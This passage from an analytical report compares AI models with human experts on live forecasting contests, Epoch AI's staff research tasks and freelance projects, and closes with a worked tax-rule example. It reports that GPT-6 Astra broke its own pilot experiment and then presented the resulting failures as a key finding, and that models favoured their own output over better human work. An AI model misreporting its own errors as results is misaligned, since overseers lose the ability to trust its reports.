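The contrast with MAI-DxO fits the prediction that models do better on cases with a known answer than on open-ended work. The evidence is weak, though, because the two systems do different tasks and may run on models of very different strength.

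### Forecasting events before they happen

Forecasting is the clearest case where answers arrive late. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between professional forecasters and *bots*, programs that use AI models to produce forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the professionals did better.

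| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus usually compares two forecasters on a yes-or-no question with a logarithmic formula:

score = 100 × ln(b / p)

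Here b is the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome, and p is the probability that the professionals gave to it. An average of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability, such as 49% where the professionals gave 60%. An average of −0.26 is equivalent to the bots giving 59.8% where the professionals gave 60%.

The summer result is a near-tie, but it doesn't prove the two teams are equally good. The p-value is 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. That value implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so either team could be a few points better. Chance could also easily explain the change since spring. The improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is much too large to attribute to chance, but scores had been getting worse for most of the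 year before that, which suggests they also depend on each season's questions and participants.

The result applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Among individuals, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, compared with nine in spring.

Other comparisons show similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench benchmark. In late August, a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success. But a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human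 forecasters on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close.

So having to wait for answers does not by itself keep models far behind experts. Models improved quickly, as predicted, but it is unclear whether training on past events was the reason. De Neufville attributes the change to models' new ability to reason through a question as a skilled forecaster would. That ability could come from training on mathematics and code, better pretraining or practice at forecasting. The missing feedback also put models at less of a disadvantage than the table's prediction might suggest, since professionals can't test a forecast before the event either.

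Nobody knew the outcomes when the bots made their forecasts, so leaked answers can't explain the result. This makes live forecasting one of the fairest tests of AI.

The scoring may also have helped. Unlike right-or-wrong grading, a logarithmic score rewards a forecaster for stating its true confidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will average about 78 points more per question than one who says 99%, because the second loses heavily whenever the event doesn't happen. People who build bots for these contests therefore have a strong reason to make them well calibrated.

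Each forecasting question also has an agreed rule for deciding what happened, which most business and policy decisions lack. A bot that predicts next quarter's sales accurately may still give poor advice on how to raise them. The results of the strategic decisions that AISI describes arrive late, and it is hard to tell what caused them, so success on Metaculus doesn't show that models are good at making these decisions.

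### Research work judged against a staff standard

Research and design involve more disagreement over what counts as good work. Epoch AI avoided part of this problem by testing models on its own staff's tasks and grading the results against its own standard. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research design. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

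Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch AI would automate a task only if a model met every requirement. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so 65% doesn't mean that they are two thirds of the way to doing the job. Every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

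A model with a high average score can still fall far short of acceptable work, because failures add up across requirements as they do across the steps of a long task. A model that met each of 20 requirements 82% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 20 in only 2% of attempts. Real errors tend to occur together, so the true figure would be higher. Failures add up in the same way across the blocking requirements in FrontierCode 2.0.

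GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment is an example of poor judgement. The model set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. The mistake caused no software error, because the program ran as GPT-6 Astra had specified. A researcher familiar with such experiments would probably have suspected the limit at once.

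In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while the human designer made a clean, simple one. Training with rubrics can make a model include too much, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with medical answers, but there is no evidence that it caused the cluttered chart.

The second round, in November, tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

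The benchmarks behind the index evidently don't measure some of what makes research work acceptable. But the size of the difference is uncertain. If the November round also had 11 tasks and one attempt at each, a 17-point gap in the average could come from two tasks on which one model did very well and the other failed almost completely. Epoch AI's staff were also judging how well AI can do their own jobs, which may have made them strict. But they removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one try, and they now partly automate that step.

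The results within the tasks fit the RLVR explanation quite well. The leading models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. In November, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. But executable feedback could produce much the same pattern, since code and data analysis are also the parts that a model can run and test, so these results can't separate the two causes.

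Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias could make them harder to improve without a checker. If a biased model acts as the judge during training, it will reward work like its own and may overlook what the human version did better.

Freelance projects show a similar gap on a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of them, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent at the benchmark's launch did so on 2.5%. Progress has been fast even where people have to judge the result, though part of the increase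 may come from better software around the models. Models released since then may well score higher.

This evidence only partly supports the prediction that models progress slowly where experts disagree. Models are still well below professional standards, but they are improving quickly. Neither test measures disagreement directly, because Epoch AI applies one organisation's standard and the Remote Labor Index compares each project with one professional's version. Another research group might disagree with Epoch AI about which work is good enough to publish.

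### A small town's tax rule, step by step

Real questions often combine several of these cases. Suppose a small town's tax on short-term room rentals rose from 5% to 7% on July 1, 2026. A resident rents out a room at $100 a night for four nights in June and six in July, and the guest pays in May. The resident asks a model how much tax is due.

The town's own website may be the only page that states the rate, and other towns charge different rates, so the explanations based on repetition and clean text both predict that a model will have trouble recalling the rule. The likely error is a fluent answer with the old rate or another town's. A well-calibrated model would search for the rule or say that it doesn't know it.

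A search can find information the model never learned, but it may return an outdated rule, a page about a different town with the same name, or a page that gives a new rate without saying which bookings it covers. These are all real documents, so the model has to check which place and date each one applies to.

**Applying the rule.** The tax is $50 if the rate depends on when the guest paid, $62 if it depends on each night of the stay ($20 for June plus $42 for July), and $70 if it depends on when the guest left. A current model should calculate all three amounts correctly and can run a short program to check them. It is more likely to misread the sentence that determines which amount applies.

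**Judging what matters.** The difference between these amounts is at most $20. It may matter much more that the booking website has already paid the tax, or that the resident never registered with the town and could face a fine. The resident didn't ask about either, and a model may leave them out or bury them in a long list of warnings, much as Fable 5.1 put too much into its chart. An experienced local adviser would probably ask about registration first.

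The table uses invented success rates to show how these steps combine. Each rate assumes that the earlier steps went well.

| Information available to the model | Has the right rule | Applies it correctly | Focuses on what matters | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own memory | 20% | 95% | 75% | 14% |
| A search engine | 80% | 95% | 75% | 57% |
| The current rule in the prompt | 100% | 95% | 75% | 71% |

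With these figures, giving a model a search engine quadruples the share of good advice, to 57%. Applying the rule perfectly would then raise that share only to 60%, whereas perfect judgement would raise it to 76%. A model that improves only at mathematics should therefore give only slightly better tax advice, even if its benchmark scores rise a lot.

Researchers could test this by asking the same questions about a hundred small towns in all three conditions and having local tax advisers grade each step separately. If models recalled the towns' rules nearly as well as national ones, or if putting the current rule in the prompt made little difference, the explanation based on repetition would be wrong for this kind of advice. If most of the remaining errors were in the calculation rather than the judgement, that would also count against the explanations based on feedback and RLVR.
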